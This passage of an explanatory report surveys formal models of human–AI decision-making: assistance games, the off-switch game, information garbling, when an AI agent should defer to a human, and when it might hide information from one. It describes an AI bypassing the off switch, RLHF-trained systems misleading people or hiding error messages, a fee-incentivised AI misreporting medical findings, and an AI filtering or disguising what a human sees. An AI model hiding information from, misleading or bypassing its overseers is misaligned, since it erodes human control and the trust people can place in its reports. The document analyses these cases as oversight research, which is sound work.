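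Researchers also define complementarity in different ways. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) mentions it in passing as performance better than the sum of the individual components. In the File Deletion game, the best pair earns 1.75 and the sum is 1.5, so the pair passes this test too. But if every outcome were worth 10 points more, the pair would earn 11.75 and the sum would be 21.5, so the pair would fail even though no decision had changed. Adding the same amount to every outcome does not affect a comparison with the better member.

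Regret measures how much a pair loses while it is still learning to work together. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study repeated rounds in which the human sees the current state, the AI agent sees only the human's action, and both then receive the same reward. Their basic measure is

regret = total reward of the best fixed pair of rules − total reward the pair actually earned

where "best" means best in hindsight, for the states that actually occurred. (They multiply the first term by a fraction, because matching all of it is computationally intractable.) The comparison pair has to work with the same limited observations as the real one, so its total can be well below the pooled optimum.

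Regret can also be measured for a pair that deletes files 400 times, with the four combinations equally common throughout. If the human decides alone for the first 100 rounds and the pair then finds its best rules, it earns 100 + 300 × 1.75 = 625. The best fixed rules would have earned 700, so its regret is 75. A second pair can use the one-bit report but also takes 100 rounds to learn how. It earns 100 + 300 × 2 = 700 out of a possible 800, so its regret is 100. The second pair earns more but has higher regret, because it falls short of its best rules by 1 per round during the first 100 rounds, compared with 0.75 for the first pair.

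None of these scores accounts for the demands on the human's attention. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, a 2022 paper, instead gives the AI assistant the goal of improving the human's decisions relative to the human's effort. One way to model effort is to subtract a penalty c whenever the human has to answer. In the File Deletion game, reporting the code type and letting the human decide then earns 2 − c. Asking only about modern code earns 1.75 − c/2, because the human has to answer only half as often. The AI agent alone earns 0.5. The pair should use the report if c is below 0.5 and ask only about modern code if c is between 0.5 and 2.5. If c is above 2.5, the AI agent should stop asking. With c at 0.8, for example, asking only about modern code earns 1.35 and reporting earns 1.2, even though only reporting reaches the pooled optimum.

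Some people would also object to the best pair without messages for reasons unrelated to payoff. Garber and colleagues designed the game to study whether an AI system would let a human switch it off, and running code without asking represents bypassing the off switch. Someone who wants the human to keep that control might prefer an AI agent that always asks, even though the pair then earns 1 instead of 1.75. Expected payoff reflects this concern only if the modeller includes it in the reward.

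### When only the human knows the goal

In the File Deletion game, both parties know how good each outcome is. In other decisions, the AI agent often doesn't know this. In the medical example, treatment had a benefit of 2 and a harm of 3, which put the treatment threshold at 60%. For a patient who hardly minds the side effects, the harm might be 1 and the threshold 33%. At a 50% chance of disease, the first patient should not be treated, but the second should. If only the doctor has talked to the patient, the AI agent cannot choose correctly, however well it reads the record.

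An assistance game treats the goal as one more fact that the human can see and the AI agent cannot. The general version is the *partially observable assistance game*, which Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, define as a Dec-POMDP with these additions:

- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, applies throughout the game and is visible only to the human;
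- a reward function R(s, a₁, a₂; θ), where a₁ is the human's action and a₂ the AI agent's;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together.

In the medical example, θ would be how much the patient minds the side effects. The AI agent knows how θ affects the reward and how likely each value of θ is, but not its true value. Its rule cannot use the reward as an input either, because the AI agent could then infer θ from the reward.

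The idea grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone wants from what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults with using this method to build helpful robots. The first is that the robot may adopt its owner's goals as its own. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should fetch coffee for the owner, not want coffee itself. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they would with nobody watching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are.

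Their solution was a game in which both parties receive the human's reward and only the human knows θ. Earlier work by Fern and colleagues also had an assistant infer a hidden goal, but treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second decision-maker, who can choose actions to teach the assistant. In 2020 Shah and colleagues generalised this to assistance games. Their definition allowed each party to observe the world imperfectly, but according to Emmons and colleagues, they did not study the consequences. Those became the subject of the partially observable version.

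The difference affects how hard the problem is to solve. In the 2016 game, both parties see the state of the world and each other's actions, so θ is the only private information. The coordinator from the previous section therefore faces a POMDP in which each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ. There is always an optimal pair of rules that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. If each party can also have private observations of the world, the problem is as hard as a general Dec-POMDP.

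### Why teaching and asking are worthwhile

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

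Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the human ignores the robot and makes two staples, they are worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each product, the first two items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that the products are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50, which brings the total to 51.

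The same comparison shows when the human should teach. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. One of each is therefore better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.554). Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earns 69.00 if the human ignores the robot and 69.27 if the human teaches, compared with a pooled optimum of 69.28.

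The human teaches because the robot's output counts towards the human's own payoff, and the robot attends to the human for the same reason, so no separate reward for teaching is needed. This is the same signalling as in Witsenhausen's example, with θ as the message.

Questions are worthwhile for the same reason. Suppose the human makes nothing, but the robot can ask which product is worth more. Without an answer, the robot does best to make 50 of each, worth 50 in total, since 90 of either would be worth 45 on average. With an answer, it makes 90 of the preferred product, worth 67.5 on average. The question is therefore worth asking if asking it reduces the total value by less than 17.5. After that, learning θ exactly would add only 0.28 on average, so the robot should usually stop asking.

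By contrast, *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat assistants, discourages clarifying questions. That method rewards single responses that people rate highly, and a question does not yet give the user what they wanted. In an assistance game, the robot is judged on the final result, so asking a question can be worthwhile if the answer improves that result. Emmons and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to share and seek information and to answer questions.

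To test teaching on a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a grid on which some squares were worth more than others. A simulated human first steered a robot around the grid, and the robot then had to collect reward alone from a random starting square. A human who only maximised reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A human who chose the route for its teaching value visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of values, the robot lost significantly less reward after the teaching routes. Because the human was simulated, the experiment shows the value of good teaching but not whether people teach this way.

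A robot also has to interpret what it sees, and it can misjudge whether the human is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two mismatches. A "literal" human acts as if alone and a literal robot expects that, while a "pedagogic" human teaches and a pedagogic robot expects to be taught. In any common-payoff game, a pedagogic human with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal human with a pedagogic robot. If both start out literal and the human switches to teaching, the payoff cannot fall, because teaching is the best response to a literal robot. If the robot switches instead, the payoff cannot rise, because the literal robot was the best response to a literal human. In the office-supplies game, the payoff is 69.27 with a pedagogic human and a literal robot, and 69.00 with a literal human and a pedagogic robot.

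### When their interests differ

When the human and the AI agent share a payoff, neither has any reason to mislead the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with the principal–agent models of economics, in which an employer must design incentives for employees with their own desires. They argue that an AI system's goals go wrong only because of missing information, since designers who could write down the right reward function could program it in. In practice, designers often have to train on a substitute, such as human ratings. Emmons and colleagues cite experiments in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people. A system trained that way does not have the shared payoff that an assistance game assumes.

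A conflict of interest can make the AI agent's reports uninformative, as the example of the doctor who has found a swelling shows. Suppose the AI agent's finding appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, which keeps its likelihood ratio at four, and the agent's reward is the patient's payoff plus a bonus for every treatment, because its maker earns a fee. If the AI agent has found nothing, the true probability of disease is 16%, and treatment would lower the patient's expected payoff by 2.21. A false report would persuade a trusting doctor to treat. The AI agent still does better by reporting honestly if the bonus is below 2.21, but if the bonus is larger, it reports a finding every time. A doctor who understands this learns nothing from the report and withholds treatment even from patients who have both the swelling and the AI agent's finding.

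An AI agent can also be partly honest. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that affect the payoff only through what the receiver does next. The classic analysis is Crawford and Sobel's (1982). In a simple version, the AI agent knows a patient's ideal dose m, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the doctor sets the dose. The doctor wants the dose to be m, the AI agent wants it to be m + 0.1, and each loses the square of the distance between the dose and their target. If the doctor believed exact reports, the AI agent would add 0.1 to each one, so a doctor who knew its goal would stop taking them literally.

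A vaguer message can still be useful to the doctor. Suppose the AI agent says "low" when m is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the doctor responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At m = 0.3, the AI agent wants a dose of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between them. It prefers the lower dose when m is below 0.3 and the higher one when m is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie. The doctor's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without any report and zero with exact honest ones. The conflict also hurts the AI agent, whose average loss is 0.041 but would be 0.01 if it could commit to reporting m exactly. For a general difference b between the two targets, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.5 − 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, no boundary is left, and the doctor can learn nothing from any message.

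Two parties with separate rewards can still share a goal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) models a human and a machine who take turns, each with private information and a separate reward. In one example, a person chooses questions to train a chatbot but can't see its weaknesses. The pair's goal is to maximise the sum of the two rewards, which is a common payoff, so neither party gains by deceiving the other. The doctor and the fee-earning AI agent would be in the same position only if each gave the other's reward as much weight as their own.

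### One reward function or two?

If the two parties have different rewards, the Dec-POMDP becomes a *partially observable stochastic game*, with one reward function for the human and another for the AI agent. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, argue that this is the right general model for software that assists people. They define the best assistance as the AI agent's rule that maximises the user's expected total reward. They still keep the two reward functions separate, rather than using a common payoff, because the assistant usually has no direct access to the user's reward and, even if it did, might sensibly pursue something else.

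The first reason is weak, because an assistance game already covers an AI agent that doesn't know the reward. The second is stronger. Gori and colleagues' example is an assistant that optimises for the long term to make up for a user's preference for quick gains. Suppose one option gives a reward of 3 now and another gives 5 at the next step. A user who discounts later rewards by half values the later reward at 2.5 and takes the immediate one. An assistant that discounts by only a tenth values the later reward at 4.5 and steers the user towards it, so no single discounted total can represent both choices.

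*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* instead models the same disagreement with one reward function, the user's, and assumes that the user may have biases that lead to poor choices. The assistant has to infer both the reward and the biases from what the user does. A user who takes the 3 may really want the 5 and be too impatient to wait for it. But the same choice also fits a user who values the present more, and Gori and colleagues note that inferring goals from data usually requires normative assumptions. With two reward functions, the modeller can represent the disagreement without first deciding whether the user is mistaken, although someone still has to decide whose reward counts when they conflict.

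A model with two reward functions also has no obvious best joint policy. If one policy gives the human a reward of 6 and the AI agent 0, and another gives them 3 and 2, the first has the higher total but the second is more equal. Gori and colleagues mention both criteria, along with the common choice of a Nash equilibrium. For an assistant, they put the user's reward first, which would favour the first policy.

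The difficulty disappears if the designer knows the human's rule and the rule never changes, because the AI agent then faces a single-agent problem. Designers of assistive software often assume this, but the assumption excludes people who adapt to the assistant, including those who change their behavior to teach it.

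## Does more information always help, and who should decide?

In the running example, where treatment had a benefit of 2 units and a harm of 3, a free examination by the doctor was worth 0.3 units at a belief of 50% and nothing at a belief of 20%. It could never have been worth less than nothing, because the doctor could have ignored the result. This is a general theorem about single decision-makers. If s is the state, a the action, R the reward and o a free observation, then

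maxₐ E[R(s, a)] ≤ E[maxₐ E[R(s, a) | o]]

On the left, the decision-maker chooses one action for all cases. On the right, the decision-maker chooses an action for each possible observation, and can still choose the same one every time.

With two parties, the designer has to choose how much to show the human, how much data to give the AI agent, and which of them makes the final decision. The theorem applies partly to this setting.

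### What "more informative" means

The theorem compares having an observation with having none. To compare two observations, researchers use a definition from the statistician David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s. One observation is a *garbling* of a second if someone who doesn't know the state could add noise to the second and get a result with the same probabilities as the first in every state.

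For example, suppose the AI agent's finding appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, while the doctor's finding, a swelling, appears in 60% and 20%. Someone with only the AI agent's result could imitate the doctor's examination by randomly reporting a swelling in 11 out of 15 cases where the AI agent has found something and in 1 out of 15 where it hasn't. They would then report a swelling in 0.8 × 11/15 + 0.2 × 1/15 = 60% of ill patients and 0.2 × 11/15 + 0.8 × 1/15 = 20% of healthy ones, the same rates as the doctor's. The examination is therefore a garbling of the AI agent's finding.

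Blackwell proved that if someone can have only one of the two observations, the more informative one is at least as good for every decision, whatever the rewards and the starting belief. Conversely, if one observation is at least as good for every decision, the other is a garbling of it.

Many pairs of observations have no such order. For example, a scan might detect half of all ill patients and never flag a healthy one. If the starting belief is 50% and the benefit and harm of treatment are 1 unit each, instead of 2 and 3, the AI agent's finding is worth 0.3 units and the scan is worth 0.25. If the harm rises to 9 units, the scan is still worth 0.25, but the AI agent's finding is worth nothing because a belief of 80% no longer justifies treatment.

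### When two parties receive the observations

Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, extend the comparison to players who share a payoff and receive different signals about the state. They call one information structure better than another if its highest possible payoff is at least as high as the other's. They make this comparison under several solution concepts, which differ in how much the players can communicate, and in each case they look for a random translation of one structure's signals into the other's.

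Garber and colleagues extend Blackwell's result to a human and an AI agent. One information structure allows at least as high a payoff as another in every game of their type if and only if adding noise can turn the first into the second. The noise must affect each party's observation separately, without using what the other party saw, but the two noise processes may share a random draw that has nothing to do with the state, such as a coin flip. Free information for either party therefore never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach, since that party could add the noise to its own observation and act as before.

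An example from the paper shows that the restriction is necessary. Suppose the human sees one coin and the AI agent sees another. Acting earns 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match, and not acting earns 0. Under the best pair of rules, the AI agent acts if its coin is heads and asks the human if it is tails, and the human agrees to act if the human's own coin is heads. They act unless both coins are tails, earning an average of (2 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0.75.

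Now suppose the human learns only whether the coins match, and the AI agent learns nothing. Even together, they can no longer tell whether two matching coins are heads or tails, so information is lost. But the pair now earns 1, because the human can act exactly when the coins differ. The change blurs both observations, but it also gives the human part of what the AI agent saw, which adding noise to each observation separately could never do.

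The result also holds beyond single-step games with finitely many options. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) proves the same equivalence for team problems with continuous actions, provided the problem can be rewritten so that no member's action affects what another observes.

More information is guaranteed to help only if the players share a payoff. Suppose two farmers agree to share their harvests before either knows whose field a storm will hit. A public forecast of which field will be hit would end the deal, and if both farmers dislike risk, both would have been better off without the forecast. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work on games with competing interests in which new common knowledge makes every player worse off.

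The guarantee also applies only to the best joint policy. A pair gains nothing from an upgrade if it keeps its old rules, and it can do worse than before if it adapts badly.

### When one party can leave the decision to the other

If more information is better, it seems that the better-informed party should decide. Garber and colleagues make this precise by generalising the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In the game, an AI agent can take an action, switch itself off or wait for the human, who then allows the action or switches the AI agent off. In the original version, the human knows everything the AI agent knows and also knows whether the action is desirable. If the human is rational, an AI agent that is unsure whether the action is desirable always waits.

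In the general version, which includes the File Deletion game, each party may have private observations. Garber and colleagues call the AI agent's observation *redundant* if it adds no information about the state beyond what the human's observation provides, meaning that O_A is independent of S given O_H. A program that only reads the doctor's notes has redundant observations, even if it sometimes misreads them. The human's observation can be redundant in the same way.

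Redundancy is a stronger condition than being a garbling. The doctor's examination is less informative than the AI agent's finding, and adding noise to that finding could imitate the examination. But the actual examination is independent evidence, and in the running example it raised the belief from 50% to 75%. An AI agent that was more accurate than the doctor would still have a reason to consult the doctor.

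Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal joint policy in which it always leaves the decision to the human. If the human's are redundant, there is one in which the AI agent never asks. The argument for a redundant AI agent has three steps:

1. Replace the AI agent's observation with an exact copy of the human's. The original observation is a noisy version of this copy, so the best achievable payoff cannot fall.
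2. In the new game, the human knows everything the AI agent knows. The human can therefore make every decision the pair would have made, and the AI agent loses nothing by always waiting.
3. An AI agent that always waits makes no use of its observation. The same rules therefore earn the same payoff in the original game, where no other pair can do better.

This works even if neither party has complete information about the state. A poorly informed doctor should still make the decision if the program has no information that the doctor lacks.

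If the AI agent can send a different message for each thing it might observe, it can tell the human everything it observed and let the human decide. Likewise, if the human can send such messages, the AI agent can decide. In the File Deletion game, a one-bit message from either party to the other was enough.

The result assumes that questions are free, that there is only one round, and that an action is worth the same with or without the human's approval. It also leaves open what to do when each party knows something the other doesn't, which is the usual case in this report.

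### Why better information can lead to fewer questions

The AI agent can always wait if the human knows everything the agent knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, the agent can wait less often as the human learns more, though one might expect the opposite. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the File Deletion game.

The human's operating system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. Only the AI agent sees the type. Running the code earns the following, and not running it earns zero:

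| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. On version 2.0, running the code always earns 3, so the human should agree to run it. On version 1, running it loses an average of 0.5 with type A code and 1 with type B, so the human should refuse. The AI agent should ask about both types of code. The pair then runs the code only on version 2.0 and earns an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

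Now suppose the human sees the full version number. The human should still agree on 2.0, which leaves four possible rules. For each one, the table shows the AI agent's best response:

| Versions on which the human agrees | Type A | Type B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 only | Ask | Ask | 1.00 |
| 1.0 and 2.0 | Ask | Run | 0.83 |
| 1.1 and 2.0 | Run | Ask | 1.33 |
| All three | Ask or run | Ask or run | 0.50 |

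The best pair of rules earns 1.33, and the AI agent now asks only about type B. A question about type A would be harmful because the human would refuse on version 1.0, where type A works, and agree on version 1.1, where it doesn't. Running type A without asking also lets the human conclude from any question that the code is type B, and therefore safe on 1.1 and disastrous on 1.0.

A designer could still keep the human in control by requiring the AI agent to ask every time. The human would then agree on 1.1 and 2.0, and the pair would earn an average of 7/6, or about 1.17. This is more than the 1 it earned with the less-informed human, but about 0.17 less than the 1.33 it would earn without the requirement.

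Giving the AI agent less information can also make it ask the human less often. In another of their examples, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, but it may introduce new ones. If the programmer is a novice, the payoff is 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs. If the programmer is an expert, it is −4, −1 or 2. All six cases are equally likely, and only the human knows whether they are a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell all three levels apart, it goes ahead when there are many bugs and asks otherwise. Only novices then agree, so the assistant tries the fix in exactly the cases with a positive payoff, and the average payoff is 11/6. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", it does best to go ahead at either level and ask only when there are few bugs. It then asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average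 payoff falls to 10/6.

Limiting what the human can tell the AI agent can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues describe a game with 20 equally likely combinations of observations. Acting earns 10 in two of them, 1 in six and −30 in the other twelve. If the human can send one bit before the AI agent chooses, the pair can act in all eight cases with a positive payoff and no others, and the AI agent asks 40% of the time. Without the bit, the pair can safely act only in the two cases worth 10. The AI agent then asks 20% of the time and otherwise switches itself off. The average payoff falls from 1.3 to 1.

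They also claim that a wider channel from the AI agent to the human can lead the agent to ask fewer questions. Their example does not quite prove this, because an agent that always asks can earn exactly as much as one that sometimes acts alone. But the claim is correct, since raising one of the example's payoffs by half makes sometimes acting alone the better policy.

All these cases have the same explanation. The two parties' observations and messages determine which sets of cases they can single out for action. More information makes more sets available, and the pair chooses the best one, which may take more or fewer questions to reach. The payoff never falls when information or communication increases, but the number of questions is a poor guide to whether the pair has become better informed. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such reversals would occur outside constructed examples.

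### A human who ignores what a question implies

In these examples, the human infers something from the fact that the AI agent has asked. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who makes no such inference and agrees whenever the action looks good based on their own observation alone. They cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps deep about the other players.

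More information can lower the payoff for such a human. Suppose the human can be in one of three situations and the AI agent observes either A or B, with all six combinations equally likely. In situation 1, acting earns 1. In situation 2, acting earns 2 if the AI agent observed A and −3 if it observed B. In situation 3, acting earns −4.

A human who can tell all three situations apart agrees only in situation 1, because acting in situation 2 loses 0.5 on average. The AI agent can do no better than always ask, and the pair earns (1 + 1)/6, or 0.33. If the human can only tell situation 3 from the other two, they agree in both situations 1 and 2, because acting in them earns 0.25 on average. The AI agent then asks after observing A and switches itself off after observing B, and the pair earns (1 + 2)/6, or 0.5.

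A human who understood the AI agent's rule could earn 0.5 with the finer observation too, by inferring from a question in situation 2 that the AI agent has observed A. The loss therefore comes from failing to make this inference. Giving the AI agent more information is still safe with a human who fails to make it, because the human's rule is fixed, so the AI agent faces a single-agent problem.

The best rules are also much easier to compute when the human ignores the AI agent's choice. A computer can then find both rules in polynomial time. In general, deciding whether some pair of rules reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, even in the one-step off-switch game.

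### When an AI agent should hide something

The AI agent in the last example would do better if it could make the human's observation less informative. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an AI agent that shares the human's goal would ever have a reason to do this, even if the human reasons perfectly. They say an action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have had the same effect on the state and the reward but given the human a more informative observation. "More informative" is meant in Blackwell's sense, so the interfering action gives the human a garbling of what they could have seen.

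Their first theorem shows that an AI agent never needs to interfere if it has no private information, meaning that the human can work out everything the AI agent observes. Any optimal joint policy that includes interference can be replaced by an equally good one in which the AI agent shows the human everything. The human knows when the AI agent would have interfered, so the human can add the noise mentally and then act as before.

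In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an AI agent installs a software package on a remote computer where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the package is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it, and the pair earns zero. If the AI agent turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The optimal AI agent therefore reveals its own errors. By contrast, earlier work they cite found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward a system for hiding error messages, because people give higher ratings when they don't see them.

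The case is different when the AI agent has private information. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of a package. Ten versions exist, but only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with the other software on the computer. The human sees which versions are available, and the AI agent knows which are compatible. The AI agent can remove any versions from the list, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. All of them interfere with the human's observation except removing nothing. The human then picks a version and earns a reward of 1 if it is both available and compatible.

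In Emmons and colleagues' formal model, all cases with at least one compatible version are equally likely. A human who sees the complete list can only guess, and picks a compatible version about 53% of the time. If the AI agent removes the incompatible versions, any version left will work, and the pair always earns 1. Every optimal joint policy in this game requires the AI agent to interfere.

The human doesn't need to know about the filter. Someone who believes the list is complete and picks anything on it will do as well as possible. Emmons and colleagues call this observing *naively*. It makes the result more relevant in practice because the human and the AI don't have to agree on a code.

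### Judging the rule instead of the action

This seems to contradict the principle that more information never lowers the best payoff. Emmons and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction by distinguishing two ways of judging interference.

The definition above applies to one action in isolation. Someone who knows only that version 7 has disappeared from the list can't tell whether the AI agent removed it at random or always removes version 7. Under this definition, a shorter list contains strictly less information than the complete one.

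A human who knows the AI agent's rule can conclude much more. If the AI agent removes exactly the incompatible versions, the human knows that every version still on the list is compatible, which they could not have learned from the complete list. They no longer learn which incompatible versions are available. But nobody could produce the filtered list from the complete one without knowing which versions are compatible, so the filtered list is not a garbling of the complete list.

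Emmons and colleagues therefore say that a rule interferes *at the policy level* if another rule with the same effect on states and rewards would give a more informative observation to a human who knows the rule. They prove that every game has an optimal joint policy without such interference. In the proof, they choose an optimal rule that leaves the human with the least uncertainty about the state. If a more informative rule with the same effect existed, it would also be optimal, because the human could add the missing noise. But it would leave the human with less uncertainty than the chosen rule, which contradicts the choice.

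| | Judged by each action | Judged by the whole rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent has no private information | Never needs to interfere | Never needs to interfere |
| AI agent has private information | Sometimes has to interfere | Never needs to interfere |
| AI agent can tell the human everything | Never needs to interfere | Never needs to interfere |

The policy-level definition can also count inaction as interference. Suppose a human is watching an AI agent that knows a door is locked. Trying the handle wouldn't open the door, but it would show the human that the door is locked. If the agent doesn't try the handle, it is withholding that information.

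Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for these cases. If the human knows the AI agent's rule, or has a calibrated estimate of which rule it follows, interference leaves the human less certain but still calibrated, because they can use Bayes' rule to account for it. Someone who wrongly assumes that the list is complete may not stay calibrated. In the version example, that person ends up with the right package but a false belief about which versions exist.

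### Why doesn't the AI agent just say so?

The AI agent could instead leave the list alone and send a message to tell the human which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every game of their type, if the AI agent can send a separate message for each thing it might observe, there is an optimal joint policy in which it never takes an interfering action. In the version example, ten bits are enough.

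They conclude that, despite the theorem, interference matters in practice even where an AI agent can send text messages. Their model leaves out the time and effort a person needs to read messages. It also assumes that the human will understand each message and act on it correctly, but they expect that people and AI systems will sometimes fail to understand each other.

The reply is persuasive for long or technical messages and less so for short ones. A note beside each incompatible version would take little effort to read, and it would let the human correct the AI agent if it was wrong about compatibility. The model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the AI agent observes compatibility perfectly. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could tell users when a system has hidden something and let them override it. A list with a "show all versions" button would do this and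 keep most of the filter's convenience.

Sometimes the AI agent needs information from the human instead. Suppose the human chooses between two computers for a job, and the AI agent will choose one for a later job. The human has a strong preference between computers built around graphics processors and those built around ordinary ones, and a weak preference between two processor brands. The AI agent doesn't know either preference. The first choice is worth at most 1 and the later one 10.

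If both available computers have ordinary processors, the human picks the preferred brand, and the AI agent learns nothing about the preference it needs to know for a later choice. The agent can learn that preference by making one computer look like a graphics machine and watching which one the human picks. The human may end up with the wrong brand, but the agent can then make the later choice correctly.

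This trick interferes at the policy level too, since it gives the human false information about the computers and nothing in return. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because there is an equally good joint policy without interference. The human could pick the first computer to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary". But few people would ignore the machines in front of them to send a coded message. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both parties can send each other unlimited messages, neither the trick nor the code is necessary. Letting only the AI agent send messages would not be enough in their model, because the human has the missing information.

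### A human who makes random mistakes

Even when the AI agent has no private information, it may have a reason to withhold something from a human who makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues model these mistakes with *Boltzmann rationality*, a standard model in which the human chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff). If β is zero, the choice is random. As β increases, the human picks the best action more reliably. For a given β, mistakes are more common when two actions have similar payoffs than when one is much better.

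In one example, the human has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting earns 0, and the better one earns 7 or 1 with equal probability. The AI agent can show the human a full manual, which gives the exact payoffs, or a summary, which identifies only the better setting. The summary is a garbling of the manual. With the summary, the human expects the better setting to earn 4 on average.

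With β = 1, the probability of choosing the better setting is eᵈ/(eᵈ + 1), where d is the difference in expected payoff:

| What the human reads | Difference in expected payoff | Chance of a mistake | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, high stakes | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, low stakes | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

With the manual, the human faces high stakes half the time and low stakes the other half, so the average payoff is (6.99 + 0.73)/2 = 3.86. With the summary, it is 3.93. A human who never made mistakes would average 4 with either. The pair does slightly worse with the manual because it reveals when the choice hardly matters, and the human then chooses carelessly.

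The summary helps only people who are reliable enough. With β = 0.1, the manual earns 2.60 and the summary 2.39, and the summary overtakes the manual only when β reaches about 0.77. A human with a low β makes many mistakes whatever the stakes, so knowing when the stakes are high is most valuable to them. Emmons and colleagues prove that full information is at least as good for any sufficiently small β. For large β, withholding information is better if it shows only how much better the best action is, and not which action is best. This advantage shrinks towards zero as the human approaches perfection.

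Emmons and colleagues also motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their formula doesn't include this effect. It assumes that the human understands both documents perfectly and makes mistakes only when choosing. If people do misread long documents more often, that would be a separate reason to prefer summaries. Conversely, the AI agent would have no reason to withhold the manual from someone who takes as much care over small decisions as over large ones.

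### The product-choice experiment

A simulation by Emmons and colleagues includes both reasons for hiding something. The human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two features with random values between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first feature of each product, while the AI agent sees the second feature of some of them. Before the human chooses, the AI agent can hide up to four products. The human then makes a Boltzmann choice among the rest, based only on the first feature. Hiding products with a low second feature gives the human some of the AI agent's information, but the human might have liked one of the hidden products.

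For each number of hidden products, the best policy is to hide the ones with the lowest second feature, using 0.5 for any feature the AI agent can't see. Emmons and colleagues estimated the average payoff with 30,000 simulated trials per setting.

In one set of simulations, the AI agent saw the second feature of two products, and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. When the human chose almost at random, the AI agent did best by hiding four products, which amounts to making the choice itself. With a more reliable human, it did best by hiding fewer, because hiding a product also removed something the human could have used.

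They also varied how many second features the AI agent could see, from none to all five. When it could see none, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff, as one would expect from their first theorem. The more second features it could see, the more products it was worth hiding, but hiding too many was still harmful.

The extreme cases are simple enough to calculate exactly. A "careful" human here always picks the product with the highest first feature among those on show:

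| Products hidden | AI agent sees nothing, careful human | AI agent sees all five, careful human | AI agent sees all five, random human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

When the human is careful and the AI agent sees everything, it is best for the agent to hide two or three products. If it hides none, the pair doesn't use what the agent knows, and if it hides four, the pair doesn't use what the human knows. The payoff is 1.33 in both cases.

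The pair could reach the pooled optimum, about 1.48, if the AI agent told the human all five second features and the human added them up correctly. Hiding the best fixed number of products closes a little over half the gap between 1.33 and 1.48. No people took part in the experiment, and Emmons and colleagues list tests with human subjects as future work.

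## How can the human's observations enter the AI agent's decision?

In the product-choice simulation, the AI agent influenced a choice that the human made. If the AI agent makes the final decision instead, it needs a way to receive the human's private observation. The human could report the observation, and the AI agent could update its belief using Bayes' rule. But many AI agents are neural networks that were not trained to accept such reports, and people often find it easier to say "turn left" than to explain why. Researchers have developed methods that require progressively less from the human, who may state a fact, suggest an action, or just decide as usual and let the AI agent draw conclusions from that decision.

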